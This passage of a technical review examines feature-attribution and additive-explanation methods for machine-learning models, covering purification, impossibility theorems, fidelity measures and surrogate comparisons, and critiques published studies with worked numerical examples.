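The interaction terms x1·x2 and |x3|^(2·|x4|) have similar variances, 0.11 and 0.10. But single-feature curves can represent about 93% of the variance of the term in x3 and x4 and none of the variance of x1·x2, so a reader cannot tell from the curves that x1 and x2 interact.

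Tan and colleagues conclude that the methods allocate interactions slightly differently and that every allocation is valid. In this test, however, the differences probably come from estimation, because partial dependence, gSHAP with the marginal value function and an ideal distilled student have the same curves in theory when features are independent.

### Temperature and feeling temperature

The bicycle data contain both the temperature and the "feeling temperature", which have a correlation of 0.988. Tan and colleagues doubled the rental count for every hour with a temperature between 15 and 18 and left all the features unchanged. They then trained a new network on the altered data and explained that network.

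They had used only temperature to select the hours, so ideally only the temperature curve would have changed, but a bump also appeared in the curve for feeling temperature. They ran a similar test on humidity, raising the label by 1.0 for values between 55 and 65. Humidity is much less correlated with the other features. Its highest correlation is 0.346, with wind speed.

The temperature test does not show whether the network or the explanation spread the effect over two features. Hours with temperatures between 15 and 18 mostly have similar feeling temperatures, so the network could have learned the increase from either feature or from both. Two bumps describe the network accurately if it used both, but if it used only temperature, the bump for feeling temperature is an error in the explanation. Changing one temperature in the network's input while holding the other fixed could show which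 features it used, although this soon produces unrealistic weather.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to completeness as a property of attributions. For example, two networks trained on the same data may each rely on a different one of the two temperatures, so a faithful ranking would differ between them.

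A preprint by independent researchers proposes averaging SHAP values over an ensemble of models. The researchers report verifying 305 theorems with the proof assistant Lean 4. This checks the deductions but not whether the definitions suit a particular use. An average over many models is also a poor guide to the one model a company has deployed.

### A product of correlated features

Two correct explanations of the same model can differ widely. For example, let f = x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are standard normal with correlation 0.9. The average output is then 0.9.

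The partial dependence of x1 at any value z is z × 0 = 0, because x2 averages zero. Both curves are therefore flat, and the whole explanation is the constant 0.9.

Yet there is an additive function that matches f closely on typical inputs. The product can be written as

x1·x2 = ½·x1² + ½·x2² − ½·(x1 − x2)²

and the last term is usually small because the two features are usually close together. To find the best fit, we can try

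0.9 + c·(x1² − 1) + c·(x2² − 1)

since curves of other shapes do not improve the fit when the features are normal. The best c makes the remaining error uncorrelated with x1². The covariance of x1·x2 with x1² is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, the variance of x1² is 2, and the covariance of x1² with x2² is 2 × 0.9² = 1.62. Therefore

1.8 = 2·c + 1.62·c

which gives c = 0.497. The fit has a variance of 1.79, and f has a variance of 1.81, so the fit explains 98.9% of the variance.

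Accumulated local effects and marginal plots give curves of the same form with other values of c. The slope of f with respect to x1 is x2, which averages 0.9·z when x1 = z, so the accumulated curve is 0.45·z² before centring. The marginal plot is 0.9·z², and adding the marginal plots for both features counts much of the same effect twice.

| Method | c | Value at (2, 2), where f is 4 | Value at (2, −2), where f is −4 | Variance explained |
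|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0% |
| Accumulated local effects | 0.45 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 98.0% |
| Best additive fit | 0.497 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 98.9% |
| Marginal plots | 0.9 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 34.0% |

Partial dependence and the best fit are both correct, but they describe different things. The flat partial dependence curve shows how the average output would change if someone set x1 by hand while x2 kept its usual distribution. The U-shaped curves of the best fit are the effects whose sum best reproduces the model on inputs like those in the data.

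The U-shaped curves would mislead a reader who used them to predict the effect of changing one feature. When x1 is 2, changing x2 from 2 to −2 moves the model's output from 4 to −4, while the additive fit stays at 3.9. This error hardly reduces the 98.9% because inputs like (2, −2) almost never occur.

### Where main effects end and interactions begin

Even an explanation that includes interactions can be ambiguous, because parts of a product can move into the main effects without changing any prediction. Lengerich and colleagues show this with an identity that holds for any numbers α and β. For the product in the running example, it is

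3·x1·x2 = 3·(x1 − α)·(x2 − β) + 3·β·x1 + 3·α·x2 − 3·α·β

With α = 0 and β = −2/3, the running example becomes x2² + 3·x1·(x2 + 2/3). The function is the same, but the main effect of x1 is now part of the interaction term.

*Purification* removes this ambiguity. It defines a pure interaction as the part of the output's variance that no smaller group of features can explain. The algorithm described in the previous section moves everything else into the simpler effects by repeatedly subtracting averages. If the features are independent, α and β become the averages of x1 and x2.

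Subtracting those averages is not enough when the features are correlated. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, purification moves the squared terms of the best additive fit into the main effects, which leaves only 1.1% of the variance in the pure interaction. With the same formula, that share would be 36% at a correlation of 0.5 and 100% with no correlation.

Lengerich and colleagues think purification should use the true distribution of the data, but in practice they have to estimate it. They tried weighting all combinations of feature values equally, weighting them by their frequency in the training data, and adding the two sets of weights. In models that predict deaths in intensive care, the risk curve for blood urea nitrogen, a feature involved in many interactions, changed with the weighting, especially near a value of 50. The curve for age barely changed in models designed to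 fit main effects before interactions.

Unpurified effects can be absurd. In a model of Californian house prices, the unpurified interaction of latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. The influence of the Los Angeles and San Francisco areas caused this result, and purification removed it.

Purification can also change a study's conclusions. A simulation study of genetic variants had concluded that random forests were not good at learning interactions. Its data came from several formulas whose interactions seemed quite different. After purification, the interaction was equally strong in every formula that had one, but the main effects in these formulas differed by up to a factor of three. Lengerich and colleagues therefore took the results to show that the forests more readily found interactions between features with strong main effects.

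How much is lost also depends on the scale of the output. If x1 and x2 are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, about 14% of the variance of x1·x2 comes from their interaction. The logarithm of the same product is log(x1) + log(x2), which has no interaction. For the same reason, a classifier can be additive in its log-odds but not in its probabilities.

### What complete attributions cannot show about nearby inputs

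Purification makes the effects unique, but it does not determine what a reader can infer from a single attribution. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that if an attribution method satisfies completeness and linearity, as Integrated Gradients and SHAP do, a person using its attributions to decide between two claims about a model's behaviour can do no better than guess at random.

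The theorem applies when the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, a condition that neural networks easily meet. The difficulty is the same as when a term added to the running example changed its slope but not its Shapley values. For a model with one feature,

f(x1) = 2·x1 + c·x1·(1 − x1)

the attribution at x1 = 1 against a baseline of 0 is 2 whatever c is, but the slope there is 2 − c, which is 2 when c = 0 and −8 when c = 10.

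Suppose someone uses an attribution to predict whether a small increase in x1 would raise a model's output. For each model whose output would rise, there is another with the same attribution whose output would fall. A rule that uses only the attribution and answers "rises" for 80% of the first group will also answer "rises" for 80% of the second, where that answer is wrong.

The same difficulty affects people who want to know which change would reverse a decision, or whether a model depends on a spurious feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then evaluating the model repeatedly. In the example, one more query at x1 = 1.1 is enough, because the output is 2.2 if c = 0 and 1.1 if c = 10.

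A limit on the model's curvature would also help. If the curvature is at most M everywhere between 0 and 1, the slope at 1 differs from the average slope by at most M/2. The average slope equals the attribution, which is 2, so the output must rise at 1 if M is less than 4. With c = 10 the curvature is 20, so the slope can differ from the average by up to 10, which is the actual difference here.

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it. It gives the slope of 2 or −8 directly, but without a bound on curvature, we cannot tell how far from the input that slope remains a good approximation.

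The theorem is about how little people can infer from attribution methods that satisfy its two properties. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which is inaccurate because Integrated Gradients satisfies both properties.

### Predicting what happens when several features are removed

Readers of an additive explanation are likely to add up the attributions. If x1 has an attribution of 5 and x2 has an attribution of 7, they will expect removing both to lower the output by 12. Completeness guarantees that such sums are correct for the full set of features, but not for smaller sets, and the errors can be large when many features interact.

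Suppose a model returns 1 if all ten of its features are present and 0 if any are missing. Removing one or more features from the full set then lowers the output by 1. Each feature has a Shapley value of 0.1, which suggests that removing one would lower the output by only 0.1. Giving each feature an attribution of 1 would be right for single removals, but it would predict a drop of 5 when five features are removed.

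No list of attributions can be right for every set of removed features. The next table gives the smallest possible total absolute error over all such sets. When the number of features d is even, giving each feature an attribution of 2/d achieves this minimum, which is one less than the number of ways to choose half the features.

| Features | Attribution of each | Sets to remove | Total error | Average error per set |
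|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 15 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 1,023 | 251 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1,048,575 | 184,755 | 0.18 |

The total error grows exponentially because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, even though the average error falls. The average is misleading too, because most sets contain about half the features, and the attributions are nearly right for those. People are more likely to ask about removing a single feature. When one feature out of 20 is removed, the predicted drop is 0.1 and the true drop is 1.

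To predict the effect of every removal correctly, a reader needs to know which features act together. This model is described exactly by a score of 1 for the whole group, which is lost if any feature in the group is missing, but that explanation is not additive in the individual features.

### When a local explanation narrows down the model

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask how much an explanation adds to what a person already knows. They start with a class of functions the model might belong to, such as all decision trees of depth three. Knowing the model's prediction at one input rules out the functions that predict something different there, and knowing the explanation further rules out those that would receive a different explanation.

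They call the explanation *informative* if this last step makes the set of remaining functions less complex. They measure complexity with *Rademacher complexity*, which is how well the functions can match random labels. One draws n inputs at random, labels each +1 or −1 by coin toss, and finds the function in the set that matches the labels best. The complexity is how good this match is on average over many draws.

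This requirement is stricter than fidelity. An explanation that only repeats the prediction is perfectly faithful but excludes no functions. For a decision tree of depth three, a gradient of zero excludes trees with a threshold exactly at the input, but the remaining trees can match random labels as well as the full set can.

The table summarises the main results. A *counterfactual* is an input that gets a different decision. An *anchor* is a rule that covers the input and other inputs, most of which get the same decision.

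| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; linear functions with small, arbitrary ripples | Linear functions; functions whose slopes are limited and change at a limited rate |
| SHAP, marginal rule | Trees of any depth; additive models made of such trees | Trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth; all differentiable functions | Trees of limited depth |
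| Anchor with exceptions | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |

The proof for gradients changes a function only in a tiny region around the input, giving it the required slope there while keeping its values at all the randomly drawn points. Limiting the slopes alone does not prevent this. The slopes must also change slowly, which is again a limit on curvature.

SHAP's failure is more surprising because it depends on outputs far from the input. Under the marginal rule, SHAP values depend on the average prediction and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep tree can match the random labels using leaves small enough to contain none of those points.

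The result for additive models shows that interactions are not the only cause. SHAP recovers the height of each of the model's curves at the input, but if the curves can jump arbitrarily, the height at one value can't be used to infer the height at the next. Günther and colleagues add that their negative results extend to any number of explanations. A person who plots thousands of attributions and sees a smooth curve is assuming that the model does not jump between the plotted points.

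A developer could supply the missing knowledge by showing that the model is simple or that its explanations are stable. For gradients, the developer only needs to certify how fast the slopes can change within some distance of the input, provided that the slopes are limited everywhere. The model need not be weak, since researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. An anchor without exceptions is informative for trees of any depth because it guarantees the decision over a whole region.

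A developer can make a harmful model's explanations look harmless, but Günther and colleagues stress that their results also hold for honest developers. They consider current local explanations unsuitable for audits and high-risk uses, and doubt that such explanations could satisfy the European Union's AI Act, whose Article 86 concerns the right to an explanation.

They go too far when they say that people cannot deduce any tangible information from these explanations. SHAP values add up to the difference between the prediction and the model's average prediction, so anyone who knows them and the prediction can calculate that average exactly, however deep the tree is. The average is a fact about the model, although knowing it does not reduce the complexity of the remaining trees. The definition they use also only classifies explanations as informative or not, so an explanation that reduces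 complexity by a negligible amount counts as informative. They leave measuring the reduction to future work.

### Attributions for narrower questions

One objection to these results is that a local explanation should account for one decision, not reveal the whole function. Günther and colleagues answer that the methods themselves examine the model at other inputs, so explanations of different inputs should constrain one another. They also doubt that anyone can judge an explanation's quality in isolation. These are good reasons to test a method on many inputs, but they do not make a correctly calculated attribution false.

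Sarpong and Commey make a more limited claim for attributions. They hold that an attribution has meaning only relative to choices such as the value function, the baseline and the path, and that researchers should report those choices. In the running example, the Shapley value of 5 for x1 is exact for a baseline of zero. It does not estimate the slope at (1, 2), so the theorem about nearby inputs is not an objection to it. However, fewer people will find the number relevant to their question under this more limited claim.

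Taimeskhanov and Garreau respond by giving up completeness, which they consider too restrictive. They define attributions for functions that are 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it, then build other models as sums of these functions. Under one natural definition, a feature's attribution is the average output with that feature fixed and the others uniform between 0 and 1. At (1, 1) in the running example, this gives 3.83 for x1 and 3.5 for x2, which sum to 7.33 although the output is 6. However, if c·x1·(1 − x1) is added to the model, neither attribution at (1, 1) shows the new slope. The added term is zero at x1 = 1, so the attribution of x1 stays the same, and the attribution of x2 changes only by a constant.

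With a fixed baseline or the marginal rule, a nonzero exact Shapley value for an applicant's age means that the model uses age, however complex the model is. A value of zero does not prove that the model ignores age, as the value for x1 at (1, −4/3) showed.

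## How closely additive explanations match the model, compared with other surrogates

An additive explanation cannot reproduce interactions, but some models have only weak ones, and tree and rule surrogates also make errors. Researchers therefore have to test which surrogate has the best fidelity. The result also depends on how they measure fidelity, because each common measure leaves something out.

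### Error on a chosen set of inputs

The most direct measure of how closely a surrogate matches the model is the root mean squared error (RMSE) between their outputs on the same inputs. For a local surrogate, the evaluator must choose how far these inputs may lie from the input being explained.

In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) draw 50,000 inputs around each explained example and compare the model's predicted probabilities with the surrogate's. They repeat the test with wider and narrower kernels. The table shows their results for a neural network trained on a diabetes dataset. LIME and LEMON both fit linear models. LEMON samples directly from the neighbourhood, while LIME samples more widely and reweights the samples. HF-LIME samples as LEMON does but fits a nonlinear surrogate.

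| Kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.055 |
| 4.0 | 0.465 | 0.192 | 0.185 |

The nonlinear surrogate's error is 93% lower than LEMON's at the narrowest width but only 4% lower at the widest, so testing a single width could give a misleading estimate of how much nonlinearity matters.

*Infidelity*, one of the measures that Sarpong and Commey review, applies the same idea to a list of attributions. It changes the input at random many times and averages the squared difference between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change. In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x2² + 3·x1·x2 at (1, 2), suppose each change resets x1, x2 or both to zero, with equal probability. The output then falls by 8, 10 or 12, respectively.

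| Attributions of x1 and x2 | Predicted falls | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, 5 and 7 | 5, 7, 12 | 6 |
| Occlusion, 8 and 10 | 8, 10, 18 | 12 |
| Best possible, 6 and 8 | 6, 8, 14 | 4 |

The best attributions come from a least-squares fit to the three falls, but they sum to 14, so they do not satisfy completeness. If the test resets only one feature at a time, the infidelity is 0 for occlusion and 9 for the Shapley values. A low infidelity therefore means the attributions suit the changes the researcher chose.

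The original formula also multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, so the attributions need to be slopes. For f(x) = 2x at x = 3 with a baseline of 0, the correct contribution is 6. If x falls by 0.1, multiplying 6 by 0.1 gives a predicted fall in output of 0.6, but the actual fall is 0.2. Contributions need to be divided by the feature's displacement from the baseline before the formula is applied.

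### Deleting the highest-ranked features

A deletion test replaces the features that an explanation ranks highest with stand-in values and measures how much the prediction changes. A large change counts in the explanation's favour. Some tests instead keep only the top features, and the prediction should then stay about the same. Others delete or insert features one at a time and report the area under the resulting curve.

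Such tests use only the ranking of the features. The attributions (2, 4), (5, 7) and (8, 10) for x1 and x2 all rank x2 first, so they get the same score, although their sums are 6, 12 and 18.

When features interact strongly, even their ranking may not matter. In the earlier example, the model returns 1 if all ten of its features are present and 0 otherwise. Deleting any feature lowers the output to 0, and further deletions change nothing, so every ranking, even a random one, has the same deletion curve.

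Stand-in values can also produce inputs unlike the training data, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. *ROAR* (RemOve And Retrain) avoids this by deleting the features ranked most important from the whole dataset, training a new model and measuring how much accuracy it loses. However, the new model can use features that the old one ignored. If a bicycle network relied on temperature, a retrained one could use the feeling temperature instead and lose little accuracy. ROAR would then wrongly suggest that temperature was unimportant to the original network.

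Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, report a case in which deletion failed to separate SHAP from LIME. They trained classifiers to predict malnutrition levels in Madagascar from 83 features and scored explanations of 30 predictions with

fidelity = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k features deleted)| / |f(x)|

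For XGBoost, a tree ensemble, both methods scored about 0.62 whether the test deleted 3 features or 82. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to the model's overconfidence. The predictions may instead have depended on one or two features that both methods ranked in the top three, in which case both explanations were good. Deleting three features at random would help decide between these accounts, but they don't report doing so. The whole dataset has only 253 records, so this case shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

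They also interpret their scores backwards. Their formula gives a score near 1 when deleting features changes almost nothing, but they read such a score as a sign that the deleted features matter. For their neural network, deleting the top three features gave 0.984 with LIME and 0.839 with SHAP. The prediction therefore moved by about 2% with LIME and 16% with SHAP, so SHAP had found the more influential features.

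The mistake also affects the "Trust Score", which averages fidelity with a measure of stability. On that network, LIME scores 0.81 and SHAP 0.73. If fidelity were reversed, SHAP would score higher, at about 0.47 to LIME's 0.43.

### Models whose contributions are known

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023) compare attributions with correct answers in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* They build each model as a sum of separate functions, some taking one feature and some taking several, so they know exactly what each function contributes to a prediction.

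An interaction contributes a single number to the model's output, while the explanations give one number per feature. To compare them, Carmichael and Scheirer link every term of the model to every attribution that shares a feature with it. Linked terms and attributions form a group, and they compare the terms' total with the attributions' total in each group.

In the running example, the interaction links everything into one group, so the test compares only the sum of the attributions with 12. The pairs 5 and 7, 2 and 10, and even 100 and −88 all pass, so the test doesn't assess how a method divides an interaction.

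*A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2021), an earlier version of the work, includes a warning score for this problem. The score is the average overlap between the features of each linked pair. Here the two main effects each have an overlap of 1 with their own attributions, and the interaction has an overlap of 0.5 with each attribution, so the score is 0.75. A score of 1 would mean that every term had its own attribution.

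Carmichael and Scheirer tested five explanation methods on 2,000 artificial models. The errors grew as the models had more features, more interactions and more features in each interaction. LIME failed to produce explanations for many of the harder models, which is the only reason it appeared to improve with more features.

They then trained generalized additive models (GAMs) and neural networks with a known additive structure on real datasets. The table gives the average cosine distance between the true and estimated contributions, which is 0 when the two are proportional. MAPLE fits local linear models with weights from a tree ensemble, and SHAPR estimates Shapley values with the conditional rule.

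| Data and model | Partial dependence | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing, GAM | 0.340 | 0.709 | 0.652 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
| Boston housing, network | 0.278 | 0.182 | 0.431 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, GAM | 0.821 | 0.781 | 0.863 | 0.000 | not run |
| COMPAS, network | 0.328 | 0.062 | 0.274 | 0.001 | not run |
| FICO credit, GAM | 0.795 | 0.949 | 0.962 | 0.003 | not run |
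| FICO credit, network | 0.761 | 0.193 | 0.270 | 0.001 | not run |
| MNIST digits, network | 0.660 | 0.253 | 0.318 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

SHAP's near-perfect scores here reflect only how accurately it estimates Shapley values. Under the marginal rule, each term of the model contributes only to the attributions of its own features, and those contributions sum to the term's value minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add that average back before comparing the totals, so exact Shapley values would have zero error in every group, however strong the interactions.

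The test puts the other methods at a disadvantage because they define contributions differently. SHAPR spreads credit among correlated features by design, and the test counts this as an error. For LIME and MAPLE, the test multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value. Even with the exact slope, this would give 2x2² for the term x2², as gradient × input does.

The experiment supports the earlier point that attributions can be wrong even when their sum is right. Across the real datasets, the rank correlation between the methods' accuracy as predictors and the quality of their contributions ranged from 0.2 to 1. These correlations are rough because there were only four or five methods to rank.

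### What a study needs to report

Sarpong and Commey name five choices that define a local additive explanation. Not every method involves all five, but changing any one of them can change the attributions, as earlier examples show.

| Choice | What it settles | Example of its effect on two attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What it means for a feature to be absent | Marginal rule: 2.5 and 3.5; conditional rule: 3 and 3 |
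| Reference | Which input or inputs serve as the baseline | (0, 0): 5 and 7; (1, 1): 0 and 6 |
| Path | How the features move from baseline to input | Straight line: 5 and 7; x1 first: 2 and 10 |
| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs the method uses | Equally weighted masks: 5 and 7; Gaussian noise: 8 and 7 |
| Conservation rule | How each unit of a network divides its output | Basic LRP: 6 and −1; deep Taylor rule: 5 and 0 |

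The last row refers to the single unit that computes 3·a − b, and the other rows refer to the running example. Sarpong and Commey conclude that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices. They advise checking that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, then comparing the choices, then estimating each method's sampling error. A disagreement is substantive only if it remains after all of these checks.

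They also propose a checklist of ten items for studies to report:

1. The model, how it was trained and the output under explanation, such as a probability or log-odds.
2. What counts as a feature, and any smoothing or rescaling before display.
3. The baseline or the set of baselines.
4. The value function or perturbation distribution.
5. The path or the scheme for sampling sets of features.
6. Which axioms the method satisfies.
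7. The number of samples or steps, the random seeds and the uncertainty.
8. A sanity check, such as whether the explanation changes when random weights replace the trained ones.
9. At least one measure of fidelity and one of stability.
10. The known problems that apply, such as correlated features.

The checklist is a proposal rather than an agreed standard, and following it does not guarantee a meaningful score. One of Sarpong and Commey's two sample reports gives TreeSHAP an infidelity of 0.012 under Gaussian noise. The report does not mention converting the Shapley values from contributions into slopes, so a reader cannot tell whether the score compares quantities of the same kind.

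### How the rival surrogates work

A *decision tree* can learn from the black box's outputs, like SAT, the additive student made of one-feature trees. Each split uses the feature and threshold that most reduce the squared error, and each leaf predicts the average of the black box's outputs for the training inputs that reach it. On the four inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2), a tree with four leaves reproduces the running example exactly, including its interaction.

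Trees are inefficient at representing sums, however. Suppose each of four features has an effect that takes four values. An additive explanation needs 16 numbers, but a tree may need a leaf for each of the 4⁴ = 256 combinations. A reader can follow one prediction down a single branch, but has to look across the whole tree to find the effect of one feature.

*Rule sets* describe groups of inputs with unusually high or low outputs. Each rule is short, but the rules can overlap or leave inputs uncovered. Tan and colleagues used an older algorithm with overlapping rules because the best rule-list methods could not predict numbers. The older algorithm gave reasonable results only on the bicycle data.

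*Additive models with pairwise terms* keep the curves and add a surface for each selected pair of features, which a reader can view as a heat map. In the running example, one surface is enough to match the model exactly. Twelve features give 66 possible pairs, and even surfaces for all of them cannot represent a pure three-way interaction. In the bicycle network, Tan and colleagues found that time of day and whether it is a working day form an important pair. Demand peaks at commuting times on working days and between ten and four at weekends. Both features also interact with temperature, so the surface for this pair is still incomplete.

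*Shapley interaction indices* do the same for a single prediction. They assign numbers to groups of features as well as to individual ones, such as the 2, 4 and 6 that n-Shapley values give in the running example. Like ordinary Shapley values, they are computed from the model's outputs on masked inputs. For 20 features and all their pairs, the reader gets up to 210 numbers.

*Sparse interaction surrogates* keep only the largest effects, whatever the number of features involved. They commonly start from a Fourier expansion, which codes each feature as s = 1 when it is on and s = −1 when it is off. For the running example at (1, 2), with a baseline of zero, the expansion is

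4.5 + 2.5·s1 + 3.5·s2 + 1.5·s1·s2

Dropping the last term leaves an error of 1.5 on every mask, the same as LIME with equal weights. A thousand-word prompt has 499,500 pairs of words alone, so a method has to find the large terms without testing each one. *SPEX* (2025) chooses its masks with techniques from error-correcting codes, which let it identify the large terms from their combined effect on the outputs. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits a tree ensemble to the outputs on random masks and extracts the large terms from the trees. ProxySHAP, described earlier, also uses trees in this way but calculates Shapley interactions.

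*Nonlinear local surrogates* replace LIME's straight lines. HF-LIME uses multivariate adaptive regression splines (MARS), which combine *hinge functions* such as max(0, x − t), which are flat up to t and then rise. Multiplying hinge functions of different features produces interactions. For inputs with x1 and x2 between 0 and 2, a MARS surrogate for the running example could be

2·max(0, x1) + max(0, x2) + 2·max(0, x2 − 1) + 3·max(0, x1)·max(0, x2)

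The two middle terms approximate x2² to within 0.25, and the rest is exact. At (1, 2) the four terms are 2, 2, 2 and 6, which sum to 12. But Shrestha and colleagues define each term's contribution as its coefficient, without multiplying by the hinge functions' values. If we add the coefficients for each feature or pair, x1 gets 2, x2 gets 3 and the interaction gets 3, a total of 8. The fidelity scores therefore apply to the fitted surrogate, not to the attributions a reader would see.

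### A comparison on five datasets

Tan and colleagues compared several surrogates for networks with two layers of 512 units. They used the bicycle data, risk scores from an online lender, the Magic classification data, the pneumonia records and FICO's credit data. The table shows how well each explanation predicts the true labels. For the bicycle and lender data, it gives the RMSE, so lower is better. The bicycle errors are probably in hundreds of rentals, since one of the fitted rules predicts a demand of 5 at five o'clock on working days. For the other datasets, it gives the AUC, the percentage of positive-negative pairs in which the positive case gets the higher score.

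| Explanation | Bicycles | Loans | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 0.38 | 1.91 | 94.06 | 82.18 | 79.37 |
| SAT | 0.98 | 2.35 | 90.75 | 82.24 | 79.42 |
| SAS | 0.98 | 2.34 | 90.58 | 82.12 | 79.51 |
| Partial dependence | 1.00 | 4.31 | 82.78 | 82.15 | 79.47 |
| gSHAP | 1.02 | 5.10 | 88.98 | 82.31 | 79.36 |
| gGRAD | 1.25 | 6.04 | 80.95 | 81.88 | 79.28 |
| Sparse linear model | 1.39 | 3.45 | 86.91 | 82.06 | 79.16 |
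| Decision tree | 0.60 | 2.66 | 91.44 | 79.38 | 78.19 |
| SAT with pairs | 0.60 | 2.13 | 90.75 | 82.23 | 79.44 |

Interactions matter most on the bicycle data, where both the tree and SAT with pairs reduce the error from 0.98 to 0.60. They also matter on the loan data, but the tree does worse than plain SAT. On the pneumonia and FICO data, SAT already predicts as well as the network, so adding pairs barely helps. The tree does worse than even the linear model on both, probably because it overfits these smaller datasets.

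Tan and colleagues conclude that explanations with interactions tend to be more accurate. This holds reasonably well for SAT with pairs, but the tree beats SAT on only two of the five datasets. The tree with an error of 0.60 on the bicycle data must also be very large, because in the same study a tree of depth 4 had an error of 1.16 and one of depth 6, with 64 leaves, had an error of 1.0. Trees of those sizes are no more accurate than SAT, even though they include interactions.

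These scores measure accuracy, not fidelity. The earlier version of the study reports fidelity as the RMSE between each additive explanation's output and the network's. For the three classification datasets, the outputs are log-odds.

| Explanation | Bicycles | Loans | Magic | Pneumonia | FICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| SAS | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
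| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| gSHAP | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| gGRAD | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

The distilled explanations have the lowest errors in every column, as expected, because they are trained to minimise this error. On pneumonia, the rankings differ between the two tables. gSHAP predicts the labels best, but its outputs are further from the network's than SAT's are, so choosing an explanation by label accuracy would not have selected the most faithful one.

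A less complex network is also easier to match. For a network with a single layer of 8 units, SAT's fidelity error on the bicycle data fell from 0.92 to 0.64. This network was less accurate, however, and SAT's error against the labels rose slightly, from 0.98 to 1.00.

Neither version gives fidelity scores for the tree or for SAT with pairs, but on the bicycle data we can estimate them. If the network's mistakes are unrelated to what the explanation misses, the squared errors should add up:

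label error² ≈ fidelity error² + network error²

For SAT, the rule gives a squared label error of 0.92² + 0.38² = 0.99, close to the actual 0.98² = 0.96. For both the tree and SAT with pairs, the same rule gives a fidelity error of √(0.60² − 0.38²), or about 0.46. That is half of SAT's 0.92, so interactions appear to remove about three-quarters of the squared fidelity error. The estimate would not work for loans, where the rule gives a squared label error of 6.7 for SAT and the actual value is 5.5.

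### Why local SHAP scores so well

Tan and colleagues also tested the original SHAP values, without averaging them into curves. The label error was 0.37 on the bicycle data, compared with 1.02 for gSHAP, and 1.99 on the loan data, compared with 5.10. They took this as evidence that SHAP excels at local explanation.

The result does not support that conclusion. SHAP values sum to the prediction minus the average prediction, so adding the average back returns the network's prediction. The label errors of 0.37 and 1.99 are therefore close to the network's own 0.38 and 1.91. Any method that satisfies completeness would match the labels as well, even one that assigned the entire difference to the first feature in the table.

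A fair test would apply the explanation to inputs other than the one that produced it. In the running example, the Shapley values give the model's exact output when both features are on, but are wrong by 3 when only one is on.

### How much interactions add in newer studies

For tabular data, the midr simulation described earlier provides the best recent evidence for including interactions. Curves alone would have left about 7.5% of the variance unexplained, while the surrogate with pairwise interactions left 0.53% unexplained on new data. However, the formula that generated the data contains no interactions among more than two features, which favors a surrogate with pairwise interactions.

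Shrestha and colleagues' results are harder to interpret. Averaged over five datasets, three kinds of model and all kernel widths, LEMON's error is 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's is 32% lower than LEMON's. LEMON's better sampling therefore reduces error more than HF-LIME's nonlinear surrogate does. The comparison with LIME is also doubtful, because LIME's error reaches 0.848 on predicted probabilities, while a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 would have an error of at most 0.5.

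Even the 32% can't be attributed to interactions alone, because a MARS surrogate can also represent curves, and LEMON's linear model can represent neither. To separate the two effects, the study would have needed a surrogate that can represent curves but not interactions.

For language models, *ProxySPEX* reports that its surrogate reconstructs outputs on masked inputs about 20% more faithfully than methods that score each feature separately, and that it needs about a tenth as many model calls as SPEX. Both methods include only selected interactions, so if they miss part of the output, either the search or the limit on the number of terms could be the cause.

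The prompt experiment by Lauziere and colleagues tested every possible prompt, so it avoids the problem of sampling. Adding interactions raised the adjusted R² by 0.13 for Mistral-7B but only by 0.04 for GPT-OSS-20B, and it still left about a fifth of the variation for GPT-OSS-20B unexplained. Ten worked examples have 375 possible interactions of two to four examples, so the gain of 0.04 is small for the number of terms a reader might have to consider.

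## What people can do with additive explanations

Surfaces and higher-order terms bring an explanation closer to the model, but they also give the reader more to take in. Tan and colleagues tested what people can do with different explanations of the bicycle network. They recruited 50 people, either PhD students in science and engineering or college-educated people who had taken a machine-learning course. Each person saw one explanation and answered six questions:

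1. Which feature matters most for predicting bicycle demand?
2. How do all the features rank, from most to least important?
3. How does predicted demand depend on the hour?
4. Which features have a positive relationship with predicted demand?
5. At hour 11, how does predicted demand change when the temperature rises from 15 to 20?
6. Where is the one error in the data?

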